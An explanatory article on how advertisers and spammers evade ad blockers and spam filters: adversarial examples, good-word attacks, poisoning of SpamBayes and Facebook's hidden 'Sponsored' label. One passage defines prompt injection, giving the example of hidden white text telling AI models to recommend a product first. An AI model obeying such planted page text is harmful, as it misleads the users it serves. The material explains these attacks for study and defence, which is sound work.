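# Advertisers Against Content Filters: How Each Side's AI Adapts, and What That Shows About Robust Classifiers

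## Advertisers, filters and the errors each side exploits

Ad filtering is the use of software to remove, label or reject advertising before a person sees it. The best-known tool is the ad blocker, a program on the user's device that stops ads from loading or hides them afterwards. PrivNet released the first one in 1996 as an add-on for the Netscape browser. Two of today's most popular blockers, Adblock Plus and uBlock Origin, date from 2006 and 2014. Filtering also happens out of the user's sight. Email providers sort out commercial spam, social networks screen the ads that businesses submit, and AI assistants read web pages, including any promotion on them, to answer people's questions.

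Most of these systems contain a classifier, a program that assigns an input to a class, here usually "ad" or "not ad". Advertisers profit from the classifier's mistakes, so they study it and change their ads, and the filter's makers respond by changing the classifier. Both sides increasingly use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote.

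### Who gains and who loses when an ad disappears

In *AdVersarial*, a security study of ad blockers, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) identify four parties in online advertising. Users browse websites. Publishers own the sites and sell advertising space on them. Advertisers pay to have their ads shown, and ad networks place those ads in the space. Large platforms combine several of these roles. Facebook, for example, publishes a feed, sells the space in it and decides which ads to accept.

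Publishers mostly give their pages away and earn their money from ads. In Scientific American's *Where Will the Ad versus Ad Blocker Arms Race End?* (2018), Rita Gunther McGrath of Columbia Business School compared this to handing out free milk and hoping to earn a living from advertising on the carton, which she thought was a mistake from the start. eyeo's *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026) estimates that 1.1 billion people blocked ads in the last quarter of 2025, more than half of them on phones. eyeo has an interest in this figure because it makes Adblock Plus and, as Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) recount in *Agentic AI*, charges larger advertisers for a place on the list of "acceptable" ads that its software lets through. The lost revenue is even harder to estimate. MediaPost reported an industry forecast of $54 billion for 2024, which has to rest on guesses about what the blocked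 ads would have earned.

Readers who block ads can still be valuable to a publisher. In *How Does the Adoption of Ad Blockers Affect News Consumption?*, Yan (2020) followed 79,856 registered users of a news site and found that those who adopted a blocker went on to read 21.5% to 43.3% more articles. A site that sells subscriptions might benefit from such readers.

Ad blockers spare users some distraction and speed up browsing. In *The Welfare Effects of Advertising Exposure*, Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti tried to put a price on these benefits. They asked 447 people with an ad blocker how much they would need to be paid to remove it for four weeks, and 356 people without one how much they would need to be paid to install it. The median answer in both groups was $20. The researchers then randomly chose half of those who named less than $20.30 to make the switch. People who gave up their blockers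 liked browsing less and were less happy with what they bought, while people who installed one had better experiences with their purchases. Total spending did not change. The design excludes people with strong feelings either way, and only 370 people completed the exit survey.

A much larger experiment found no such effect. Facebook kept ads out of the feeds of a random subset of its users for years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared users with and without ads, 53,083 in all, and found no significant difference in how much they valued the service. Several of the researchers come from Meta, Facebook's owner, but the sample is large enough that the result deserves to be taken seriously. Both results may well be right, because an ad in a Facebook feed is one more post to scroll past, whereas ads on the open web also slow the page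 down and cover the text.

Neither experiment measures privacy or security. When a page with a targeted ad loads, an automatic auction broadcasts data about the visitor and the device to prospective bidders. In October 2026 The Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* documented how an Israeli firm, Discover-Tech, used this system to single out individuals and infect their devices with spyware without them clicking on anything. Smalley (2026) reported in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* that the victims included at least 45 journalists at Al Jazeera.

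The advertiser's own loss is the least certain. eyeo cites research in which people with ad blockers who were forced to see banner ads spent 10 to 20% less time on the page and thought worse of the site. An ad that gets past a blocker may still sell nothing. But ad networks and publishers commonly earn money when an ad appears or is clicked, whether or not it leads to a sale, so they have reason to fight blockers even when the advertiser has little to gain.

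### Where a filter can sit, and who can inspect it

An ad blocker runs on the user's device, and anyone can install a copy. Tramèr and colleagues therefore assume that its opponents can reverse-engineer it and test a new ad against the blocker before releasing the ad. Most blockers also rely on filter lists, which are shared sets of mostly hand-written rules naming the addresses and page elements to block. These lists are also public. Anyone can read EasyList, the standard one, or start a rival version of it.

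The protection a blocker gives depends on when it acts. Cancelling the request for an ad also keeps out the tracking code, and any malicious code, that would have come with it. Covering the picture after it loads does little more than spare the user the distraction. Protection also depends on what the browser allows. Google's Manifest V3, a rewrite of the rules for Chrome extensions, makes blockers declare their filtering rules in advance instead of judging each request as it occurs. In browser tests, *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) found no significant loss of effectiveness for any blocker except one, although many had expected blocking to become much weaker.

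A platform reviews ads on its own servers, so outside researchers have no model to examine. Advertisers learn only whether their ad passed and perhaps which policy it broke, and users learn even less. A platform also turns away a paying customer when it rejects an honest ad, whereas a user loses nothing when a blocker stops too many ads, as long as the page still works.

The newest filters are inside AI assistants that read pages for the user. There may be no separate filtering program, only a language model that selects which parts of a page to include in its answer. The user rarely sees what the model left out. The company behind the assistant usually keeps the model on its own servers, although anyone can download and examine an open-weight model. An advertiser that can't examine the model can still question the assistant every day and record when the answers mention its product.

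### Counting the errors

A filter can block something that is not an ad (a false positive) or let an ad through (a false negative). Suppose a browser makes 100 requests while loading some pages, and 30 of them fetch ads. If the filter blocks 24 of the ads and 4 harmless items, such as a menu or a photograph, it has made 4 false positives and 6 false negatives.

Recall is the share of real ads that the filter caught, 24 out of 30, or 80%. Precision is the share of blocked items that were ads, 24 out of 28, or 86%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.83. It stays low if either number is low, so a filter cannot get a high F1 by blocking everything.

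The advertisers then rework the 24 ads that the filter caught, and 18 of the new versions get through. The attack success rate, which is the share of attacked items that the classifier gets wrong, is 18 out of 24, or 75%.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ads caught | 24 | 6 |
| Ads missed | 6 | 24 |
| Harmless items blocked | 4 | 4 |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |
| Precision | 86% | 60% |
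| F1 | 0.83 | 0.30 |

Precision drops even though the filter makes no new false alarms, because it still has the same 4 false alarms but now only 6 correct catches. Plain accuracy hides most of the damage. It falls only from 90% to 72%, but a filter that blocked nothing would score 70%.

Real filters trade missed ads against false alarms. Tramèr and colleagues tested ways of spotting the AdChoices logo, a small icon that many ad networks place on targeted ads. Matching against a list of exact copies found 8 of 41 logos and raised no false alarms among 824 other images. A looser comparison found 38 logos but raised 3 false alarms.

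Sites can exploit a filter's false positives as well as its misses. A honeypot is harmless content that looks like an ad to a filter. If it disappears from the page, the site's code can detect that the visitor runs a blocker and refuse access. In 2018, about 30% of the 10,000 most visited sites could detect blockers. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Facebook put honeypots in ordinary users' posts, so that a blocker that mistook them for ads would remove posts by friends. When a filter's makers broaden its rules to catch missed ads, they make honeypots easier to create.

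### Inputs that someone built to fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed to make a classifier get it wrong. If x is the original, say the pixels of a banner ad, the altered version is x + d, where d is a small change to each pixel. A common definition of "small" is that no pixel changes by more than a limit ε. In some of their attacks, Tramèr and colleagues set ε to 2/255 of the full brightness range, a change that a person looking at the ad would not notice.

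An attacker who has the model can find d using its gradient, a list with one number per pixel. Each number measures how fast, and in which direction, the classifier's "ad" score would move if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker nudges every pixel in the direction that lowers the score, trims any change that exceeds ε, recomputes the gradient for the new picture, and repeats. Each nudge has little effect alone, but a banner has many thousands of pixels, and all the nudges push the score the same way.

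How well this works depends on the attacker's access to the model. White-box access means knowing the whole model, as with a blocker the attacker has downloaded. Grey-box access means knowing part of the model or being able to query it freely, which is roughly the position of a company that tests its product pages on a commercial assistant. Black-box access means seeing only limited outputs, such as the rejection notices from a platform's ad review. The US standards institute NIST (2025) counts free querying as black-box in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The narrower definition of black-box is more useful for advertising, because someone who can run ten thousand trials in an afternoon is far better off than someone who receives a few verdicts a week.

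Keeping a classifier's details secret protects it less than defenders might hope. According to NIST, recent attacks that rely only on queries typically need fewer than 1,000. Attackers can also train a substitute model, use its gradients to find an input that fools it, and try that input on the real target. Many use simpler methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake sites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of gradient search.

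An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Stock attacks from a library are not tailored in this way, so surviving them alone is a weak test of a defence. Prompt injection is text placed in content an AI model will read, in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction. The attacker aims to change the model's task, rather than push a score across a threshold as with an adversarial banner. For example, a shop might add white text on a white background to a product page, telling any AI assistant to recommend that product first.

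### Why this differs from ordinary change

Every classifier that works on live data has to cope with change. Publishers redesign their sites, new ad formats become popular, and rules that worked last year stop matching. These changes are not responses to the filter, and retraining on fresh data usually repairs the damage. Tramèr and colleagues describe how Facebook, by contrast, kept rewriting the hidden page code behind the word "Sponsored" to break the rules blockers used to find it, while readers still saw the same word.

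The filter in the example misses one ad in five, so an ad redesigned with no thought of the filter still has around a 20% chance of getting through. An advertiser with a copy of the filter can instead make ten versions, test them all and publish one that passes. If each version has an independent 20% chance, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The measured recall of 80% was correct for ads that nobody had selected for passing the filter, but it is a poor guide to how well the filter catches ads chosen that way. Retraining on the ads that got through helps until the advertiser makes and tests another batch.

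### What the advertiser cannot change

Advertisers are also limited in how they can change an ad to get it past a filter. An unreadable ad is useless, because a person still has to notice it, understand it and want the product. There are also technical limits on changing web addresses and text. Pixels can be changed by tiny amounts, but a changed web address may no longer lead to the ad server, and a sentence with one word swapped may mean something else. NIST notes that applying methods from image research to such material often produces examples that could not exist in practice.

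The law also limits how far advertisers can disguise ads. The 2015 *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, treats a promotional message as deceptive if people are likely to mistake it for independent content and that belief could affect what they do. The agency was already applying this principle in 1968, when it considered a newspaper column that praised local restaurants for money and suggested printing the word "ADVERTISEMENT" in clear type close by. It had also warned that an ad could copy a news article so closely that even the label would not help. In the European Union, Article 26 of the Digital Services Act, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to mark each ad clearly and in real time, and to name the party behind it.

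Disclosure rules protect people, so they govern what a person can perceive. A lawful ad must carry a visible label, which filters can search for. The rules also leave advertisers considerable freedom to change ads in ways people can't perceive. Tramèr and colleagues point out that their altered ads break no disclosure law because the ads look unchanged to a human reader.

Native ads test the rule by imitating the content around them. The FTC observed that publishers had turned to such formats partly to reach people who skip or block ads. EMARKETER's *FAQ on ad blocking* still tells marketers in 2026 that blockers stop native ads less often than standard display ads, though it says the rates are hard to verify. All of this assumes that advertisers care about the law. Tramèr and colleagues assume that publishers and ad networks do, but they don't assume this of advertisers, some of whom have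 used ad networks to spread malware.

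## Email spam and the first learning filters

Email spammers rarely care about disclosure law, and sending one more message costs them almost nothing. Early filters relied on hand-written rules. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham reported that one simple rule, looking for the word "click", caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But after six months of writing rules, he found the last few percent of spam very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

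Graham then used a program to find the words that best distinguished spam from legitimate mail. It counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 messages of each kind, including the formatting code and the headers, the technical lines that record a message's sender and route. Some of the best clues were ones he had never thought of, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. The new filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail, although Graham had both trained and tested it on his own mail.

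Two papers at a 1998 conference had described filters of this kind four years before Graham's essay, one by Pantel and Lin and one by a group at Microsoft Research. Graham heard of them only after his essay came out. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, he guessed that nobody had adopted these filters because Pantel and Lin's, the better of the two, caught only 92% of spam and had 1.16% false positives.

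### How the filter combines words

These filters use naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. A word's likelihood ratio is the share of spam messages that contain it, divided by the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The filter starts with the odds that any incoming message is spam and multiplies them by the ratio of each word it finds:

odds after reading = odds before × ratio of word 1 × ratio of word 2 × …

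The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently within spam and within legitimate mail. The filter works well even though this assumption is false. For example, spam that contains "special" is more likely than other spam to contain "offer".

Suppose the odds of spam start at 1 to 1, and a message contains three words that are each 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. The odds become 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000 to 1. The spammer then adds ten innocent words (Graham's examples include "though", "tonight" and "apparently"), each three times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Together they divide the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which leaves about 0.14 to 1. The filter now calculates a 12% probability of spam and lets the message through.

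Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each suspicious word then adds 3.0 to the message's score and each innocent word subtracts 1.1, so the total is 9.0 − 11.0, or −2.0. A naive Bayes filter is therefore a list of weights, one per word, and a threshold. Anyone who can find the words with the most negative weights can get past it by adding those words to a message.

Graham saw this happen by accident. One spam message advertising a service for programmers got through because it was full of words from his real mail, such as "perl", "python" and the surname of a friend. He wasn't very worried, because those words would have been neutral for most people. He wanted each user to have a personal filter, so that a spammer would have to guess a different vocabulary for every recipient. In his own mail, mentioning the programming language Lisp was almost enough to get a message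 through.

### Finding the good words

Large email providers can't always personalise filters this way, because most users label few messages. For their 2005 paper *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained filters meant for all users on 500,000 messages that volunteers from Microsoft's Hotmail email service had marked as spam or legitimate. They then measured how many words a spammer would have to add to each message to get half of the blocked spam through.

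Lowd and Meek tested two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. Both add up weights and compare the total with a threshold, but the maximum entropy filter sets all its weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. It missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when both wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. Ten percent is a very high rate of false alarms, though Lowd and Meek attribute part of it to users who mislabelled messages or disagreed about what spam is.

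In a passive attack, the spammer has no access to the filter and has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made spam easier to catch, because spammers had already been filling their messages with them. Common English words helped, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked far better.

In an active attack, the spammer has an account behind the filter and can see which test messages arrive. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, then changes the accepted message into the blocked one a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The resulting message is only just spam. The spammer then adds each dictionary word to it in turn, and any word that gets it accepted is a good word. A longer version of the attack also ranks the good words by strength.

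| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best passive list | 112 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 20 | about 3,100 and 4,300 |
| Strongest good words | 29 | 9 | about 62,000 and 69,000 |

The more accurate filter was easier to beat with active attacks than naive Bayes. It gave some words very large negative weights, which made it more accurate on ordinary mail but let attackers hide a spam message by adding a few of those words. When Lowd and Meek forced the weights to be smaller, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but naive Bayes was still harder to beat.

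Sending 60,000 test messages may be worthwhile if it lets a spammer get enough messages through. Lowd and Meek point out that 100,000 would be reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

Of the defences considered, only frequent retraining worked. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but the spammer could hide the words in paragraphs copied from the web. If the filter gave random answers near the threshold, the spammer could repeat each test and average the results. The quicker of the two active attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% for naive Bayes and by nearly 100% for maximum entropy. After retraining on mail that included the altered spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack.

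However, the attacks on the retrained filters used the same word lists as before. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter's makers can retrain it faster than spammers can find new words.

### Spam filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) asked whether a filter could prepare for a spammer's next move before seeing it. They modeled the contest as a game in which both sides have gains and losses. In the simplest version, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses 1 point for each added word. The filter gains 1 point for each correct decision and loses 1 for each missed spam. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the run, for each legitimate message it blocks.

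The spammer moves first, against an ordinary naive Bayes filter. The message's score exceeds the threshold by some gap. Each possible change i lowers the score by gᵢ and costs cᵢ, and the spammer wants the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap:

minimise the sum of cᵢ, subject to the sum of gᵢ ≥ gap

If even the set that uses the fewest points would use more than a successful message is worth, the spammer leaves the message unchanged. When every word uses the same number of points, the spammer does best by adding the most innocent words first. In the worked example, with the threshold at even odds, the gap is 9.0 and each innocent word closes 1.1 of it, so nine words are enough. They use 9 points and a successful message is worth 20, so the spammer adds them.

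The filter's best reply is to reason backwards. Given a message x′ that looks innocent, it asks which spam messages the spammer would have turned into exactly x′, and adds up how common those originals are:

P(x′ | spam, after changes) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would turn into x′

The filter compares how often altered spam would look like the received message, x′, with how often legitimate messages do, and weighs the result by how harmful each kind of mistake is. A message with just enough innocent words to score below the spam threshold now looks suspicious, because many altered spam messages would score there too.

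Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the penalty for blocking good mail set at 10, naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages before the attack. When the spammer could add words, naive Bayes missed all 481, while the filter that worked backwards from the spammer's changes missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, that filter missed 164 spam messages and naive Bayes missed 408.

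These results depend on each side having the other's parameters. The spammer knows every weight in the original filter but does not know that the filter has adapted. The filter is given what each change costs the spammer and what a delivered message is worth, and it is designed on the assumption that the spammer always picks the lowest-cost disguise. Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic. Suppose a spammer, through carelessness or caution, adds several more innocent words than necessary. No spammer who minimised costs would have produced that message, so the sum in the filter's formula contains no disguised originals. The filter, though optimal against a cost-minimising spammer, then treats the message as plain naive Bayes would and lets it through.

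Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, and it never stabilized when the spammer could add words. The spammer added certain words typical of legitimate email, the filter learned to associate them with spam, and the spammer dropped them. Once the words disappeared from spam, the filter again treated them as signs of legitimate email, and the spammer went back to using them. Researchers using later game models look for a stable outcome rather than a cycle like this one.

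In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter and studied how an attacker could learn enough about it to get through. They found efficient ways to do this against filters that add up weights.

### Turning retraining against the filter

Retraining lets a filter recover from good words, but it also lets spammers write part of the filter's training data. When a filter learns from spam full of innocent words, it starts to treat those words as signs of spam, even in legitimate mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviewed two early tests in which adding common words to spam cut a filter's precision, from 84% to 67% in one and from 94% to 84% in the other.

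*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how an attacker could deliberately corrupt the training of SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The attacker could send messages but could not choose their headers, and the victim correctly labelled them all as spam. Each message contained about 90,000 common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. When these messages made up just 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. At that error rate most people would switch the filter off, which would let all the spam through.

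The attack was less subtle than it sounds from the 1% figure, because the messages were enormous. At 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined. A simple limit on message length might have stopped them.

A second version of the attack is much harder to notice. The attacker picks one future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and sends spam containing words that the message will probably contain. With 300 of these spam emails added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets, though there were only 20 targets.

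Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new message, and discards the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse. The defence caught every dictionary-style attack message and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not detect attacks aimed at a single future email, because it tests the filter on old mail and the damage appears only when that email arrives.

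### What a spammer earns

Graham thought filters could defeat spam without catching all of it. If they forced spammers to weaken their sales pitches, fewer people would respond and fewer businesses would use spam. He put the response rate to spam at 15 per million at best, compared with 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue.

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues estimated how often spam led to a sale. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers under criminal control) that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages. People who clicked on an advertisement for an online pharmacy reached a harmless copy of the shop, which took no payment. The researchers counted a visit to the purchase page as a sale.

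| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 |
| "Sales" | 28 |

That is about one sale for every 12 million messages. The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days, or roughly $8 per million messages. Kanich and colleagues controlled about 1.5% of the network, and they estimate the whole campaign could have earned around $3.5 million a year, before the pharmacy and the spammers split the money. They warn that this estimate rests on very few sales from one campaign.

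Hiring someone to send spam cost a little under $80 per million messages, about ten times the pharmacy campaign's revenue per million. The campaign could make money only if sending cost far less than that, and the researchers suspect that Storm's operators were advertising for themselves. If they are right, even a small rise in the cost of delivering a message could have made the business unprofitable. Filters were already raising that cost considerably. In the researchers' test accounts, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the pharmacy messages reached an inbox at Gmail or Yahoo, and none did at Hotmail.

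### Signals that cost something to fake

Spammers can change the text of a message with almost no effort. Storm's software varied the wording and subject line so that no two copies of a message looked the same. Graham guessed that spammers would find headers harder to disguise than text, because they would have to keep changing the computers that sent their mail.

Defenders shared lists of internet addresses that had sent spam. According to Kanich and colleagues, these lists pushed spammers to relay their mail through other people's machines and led to the large botnets. The lists still helped. After a computer in the Storm botnet appeared on a major blocklist, most email domains accepted a smaller share of its messages, although filters recognising the text could have caused some of that drop. Many small domains seemed to have no working protection.

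Sender authentication makes a reputation harder to steal. The owner of a domain, such as a bank, can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail (a standard called SPF) and add a cryptographic signature to each message (DKIM). A third standard, DMARC, lets the owner tell email providers what to do with mail that fails these checks. A spammer can still register a new domain and pass every check. But a new domain has no history, and if recipients report its mail as spam, the spammer has to start again with another. Building a good reputation takes time and mail that people want, so it is harder than adding ten innocent words to a message.

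An experiment with AI-reworded spam shows how much the headers matter. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to make old spam less aggressive while keeping the links. They then ran it through SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. The filter missed 9.4% of the reworded spam when the messages kept nearly all of their original headers, and 73.7% when the researchers removed most of them. Swapping individual spam words for milder ones hardly worked in either case.

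The 73.7% comes from only 137 messages. Removing the headers had already let 91% of the spam through before any rewording, and the 137 came from the remainder that SpamAssassin still caught. The spam was also almost 20 years old, and the filter ran with its default settings. The study is therefore weak evidence about how modern filters cope with AI-written text, but better evidence that SpamAssassin relied heavily on information that rewriting the text does not change.

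Spammers can sometimes take advantage of a reputable service by hosting their links on it. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested AI email agents with real phishing links, favouring those on services that AI models tend to trust, such as Google Docs and GitHub Pages. A filter can't simply block Google Docs, because too many honest people use it.

### AI-written spam and AI filters

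By April 2025, at least 51% of the spam in a collection of malicious emails was AI-written, according to researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda. They ran three AI-text detectors on hundreds of thousands of emails, after calibrating them on almost certainly human-written messages from before ChatGPT's release. The 51% is a cautious estimate from the most precise detector. For emails that impersonate a colleague or supplier to get money, the figure was only 14%. The collection contained only messages that Barracuda's email filters had caught, so the AI-written share of spam that reaches inboxes could be higher or lower.

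The spammers had not changed their tactics much. The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that they mainly used AI to fix typos and grammar. They also used it to write several versions of the same message, as Storm did with templates, but more fluently. Bad grammar used to help both filters and readers recognize spam, and that clue is disappearing. Josten and Weis paid about 0.17 cents to reword each message. At that rate, a million individually written messages would cost $1,700, far more than it used to cost to send them, but a spammer can spread the expense by sending each version to thousands of people.

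Personalised messages could change the economics more. In 2026 *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* reported an experiment with 7,700 people. A program searched the web for each person's email address and had a language model write a message based on what it found. These messages got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, and the personalisation cost very little. Generic messages did equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, so the gain came from the personal details rather than better prose. The experiment measured clicks on phishing links, not purchases, and nobody has repeated the Storm measurement with AI-written advertising. But if sales rose in the same proportion, a campaign could remain profitable even if a filter caught considerably more of its mail.

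Language models can also filter phishing emails well. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, on 381 emails. The model classified 97.25% of them correctly and raised no false alarms. The sample is too small to show that false alarms are rare enough for everyday use. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, a filter with a true false-alarm rate of 0.8% could have flagged none of them. At that rate, someone who receives 50 legitimate emails a day would lose one every two or three days.

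A model that scores well on old spam may be relying on mistakes that spammers no longer make. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* argues that the clumsy phishing in older collections no longer resembles what AI email agents will face, and its phishing messages were written with a recent Google model.

Advertising is harder for these models to identify than fraud. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) built a collection of 3,300 real emails and 19,800 AI-written variants, divided into phishing, spam and legitimate mail. It tested Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro without giving them examples to learn from. Both were good at spotting phishing but struggled to tell spam from legitimate mail, and their results depended on whether they could see information such as the sender. A fake bank login page is fraudulent whoever receives it, but a sale announcement can be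 junk to one person and welcome to another. In 2002, Graham proposed giving every user two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, so that the filter could learn the difference from them.

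## Filter lists against Facebook and YouTube

Users also report ad blockers' mistakes, but volunteers usually turn the reports into rules by hand. A filter list can hold tens of thousands of these rules. Most cover one narrow case, so a volunteer can often block a missed ad in minutes, and an advertiser can sometimes get around the new rule just as quickly.

### What a rule does

When a browser opens a page, it sends separate requests for the pictures, scripts and ads on it. The blocker compares the address of each request with the list and cancels those that match. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Disrupting Anti-Adblockers Using Differential Execution Analysis*, give this example:

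`||doubleclick.com^$third-party`

The rule cancels any request to doubleclick.com that comes from a page on another site. The two bars mark the start of a domain name, the caret marks its end, and the words after the dollar sign add a condition.

Some ads arrive as part of the page, so there is no separate request to cancel. Another type of rule hides them:

`aol.com###banner_div`

This means "on aol.com, hide the element with the ID banner_div". The site's programmers chose that ID and can change it at any time.

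Lists also contain exceptions, which start with @@ and allow something that a broader rule would block. Volunteers add them when a rule breaks a site. *Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2018) counted 71,217 rules in EasyList. About 47% cancelled requests, 44% hid elements and 9% were exceptions.

### Upkeep and dead weight

Anyone can propose a rule on EasyList's forum or on the code-sharing site GitHub. The forum has more than 6,000 members, but Snyder and colleagues found that five people had made 77% of the changes. The median time between changes was just over an hour. Over nine years, contributors added 124,615 rules and removed only 52,146. Half of the removed rules had been on the list for more than 3.8 years.

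To find out how many filter rules were still being used, Snyder and colleagues visited 10,000 websites every day for 74 days in 2018. Half were the most popular sites on the web, and half were a random sample from the rest of the top million. The researchers recorded every request and checked which rules would have matched it. About 90% of the blocking and exception rules never matched a request, and only 4,038 did. A single rule from 2010, aimed at addresses containing ".com/ads/", matched 748,330 times. Volunteers added about 30 rules a day during the study, and fewer than one in ten of these matched a request.

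Snyder and colleagues conclude that the unused rules give people no benefit in common browsing. That is a little harsh, because their crawler never logged in, connected only from the United States and opened at most four pages per site each day. A rule for a small site outside the sample would count as unused even if it worked perfectly. The study also left out the rules that hide elements. But the extra rules do slow a blocker, because it has to check requests against all of them. The researchers built a version of Adblock Plus that checked the useful rules first and the rest in the background. It was 62.5% faster and kept more than 99% of the blocking.

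Some rules stop working because advertisers get around them. Snyder and colleagues found about 2,000 cases in which a blocked file reappeared at an address that the rule didn't cover. Most of these files had moved to a different domain. In other cases, the advertiser removed a telltale part of the address, such as the banner's dimensions. One ad on etherscan.io was no longer blocked after "/images/ad/" in its address became "/images/gen/".

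However, these cases came from a minority of advertisers, and blocking rates did not generally fall back after a new rule appeared. *Investigating the effectiveness of web adblockers* (2019) found instead that EasyList's rules lost about 0.2% of their effect each day, or roughly 15% over the period measured, and attributed this to websites and advertisers responding to the rules. But ordinary redesigns would cause the same decline. Snyder and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they followed identical files from one address to another, and it suggests that most advertisers don't try to evade the list, while a few put a lot of work into it.

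### Facebook's "Sponsored" label

Facebook has probably worked harder than anyone else to get its ads past blockers. AfterDawn's *uBlock Origin gives up* (2026) explains that most sites get their ads from outside companies, but Facebook sends ads from its own servers. A blocker therefore has to find the ads inside the feed and hide them.

In August 2016, Facebook removed the clues in its page markup that ad blockers used to identify ads. Fortune (2016) reported that EasyList's volunteers had a new filter within days. Facebook complained that this filter also hid posts from friends and family, according to The Week's *Facebook locked in a vicious ad-blocking cycle*.

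Commentators disagreed about who would win. Ingram (2016) predicted that Facebook would, in an article headlined *Here's Why Facebook Is Always Going to Win the Ad-Blocking War*. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook Can't Win Against Ad Blockers, and Here's the Proof* described the opposite argument, made by Arvind Narayanan, one of two Princeton researchers who had built a tool that looked for the visible word "Sponsored". He argued that because Facebook had to label its ads clearly, software could always look for the same label that people saw.

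Facebook then made the label hard for software to find while leaving it readable on the screen. The simplest method was to split up the word. *How Facebook Avoids Ad Blockers* shows a version in which each letter of "Sponsored" has its own element and is stored in an attribute, a setting attached to that element, instead of in the page's ordinary text. A search of the text for "Sponsored" finds nothing, but a rule can still look for an element with an S followed by one with a p, and so on.

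Facebook also added extra letters to the "Sponsored" label, as the BBC's *Facebook's hidden battle against ad-blockers* described. The code contained "SpSonSsoSredS", and the page's style instructions hid four of the S's. At first this made the ads easier to find, because no ordinary post contained that string. According to *ALL facebook.com issues*, a GitHub discussion among users and volunteers who write rules for uBlock Origin, a rule that hid every post containing the string worked for roughly two and a half months. Then Facebook put the string into ordinary posts as well and hid all of it there.

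| | In the code | Hidden by the style instructions | On the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad | SpSonSsoSredS | Four of the S's | Sponsored |
| Ordinary post | SpSonSsoSredS | Every letter | Nothing |

A blocker that still searched for the string would now hide ordinary posts by mistake. To tell those posts from ads, it had to work out how the style instructions affected each letter. uBlock Origin has a type of rule for this, but Facebook used different style names for different users, so a rule that worked for one person could fail for another. Rules based on the label also had to cover every language in which Facebook shows it.

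Volunteers looked for other clues. According to the BBC, one solution relied on the name of the box around the label, "feed_subtitle". Two days later Facebook had changed the name to "feed_sub_title_" followed by a long series of numbers.

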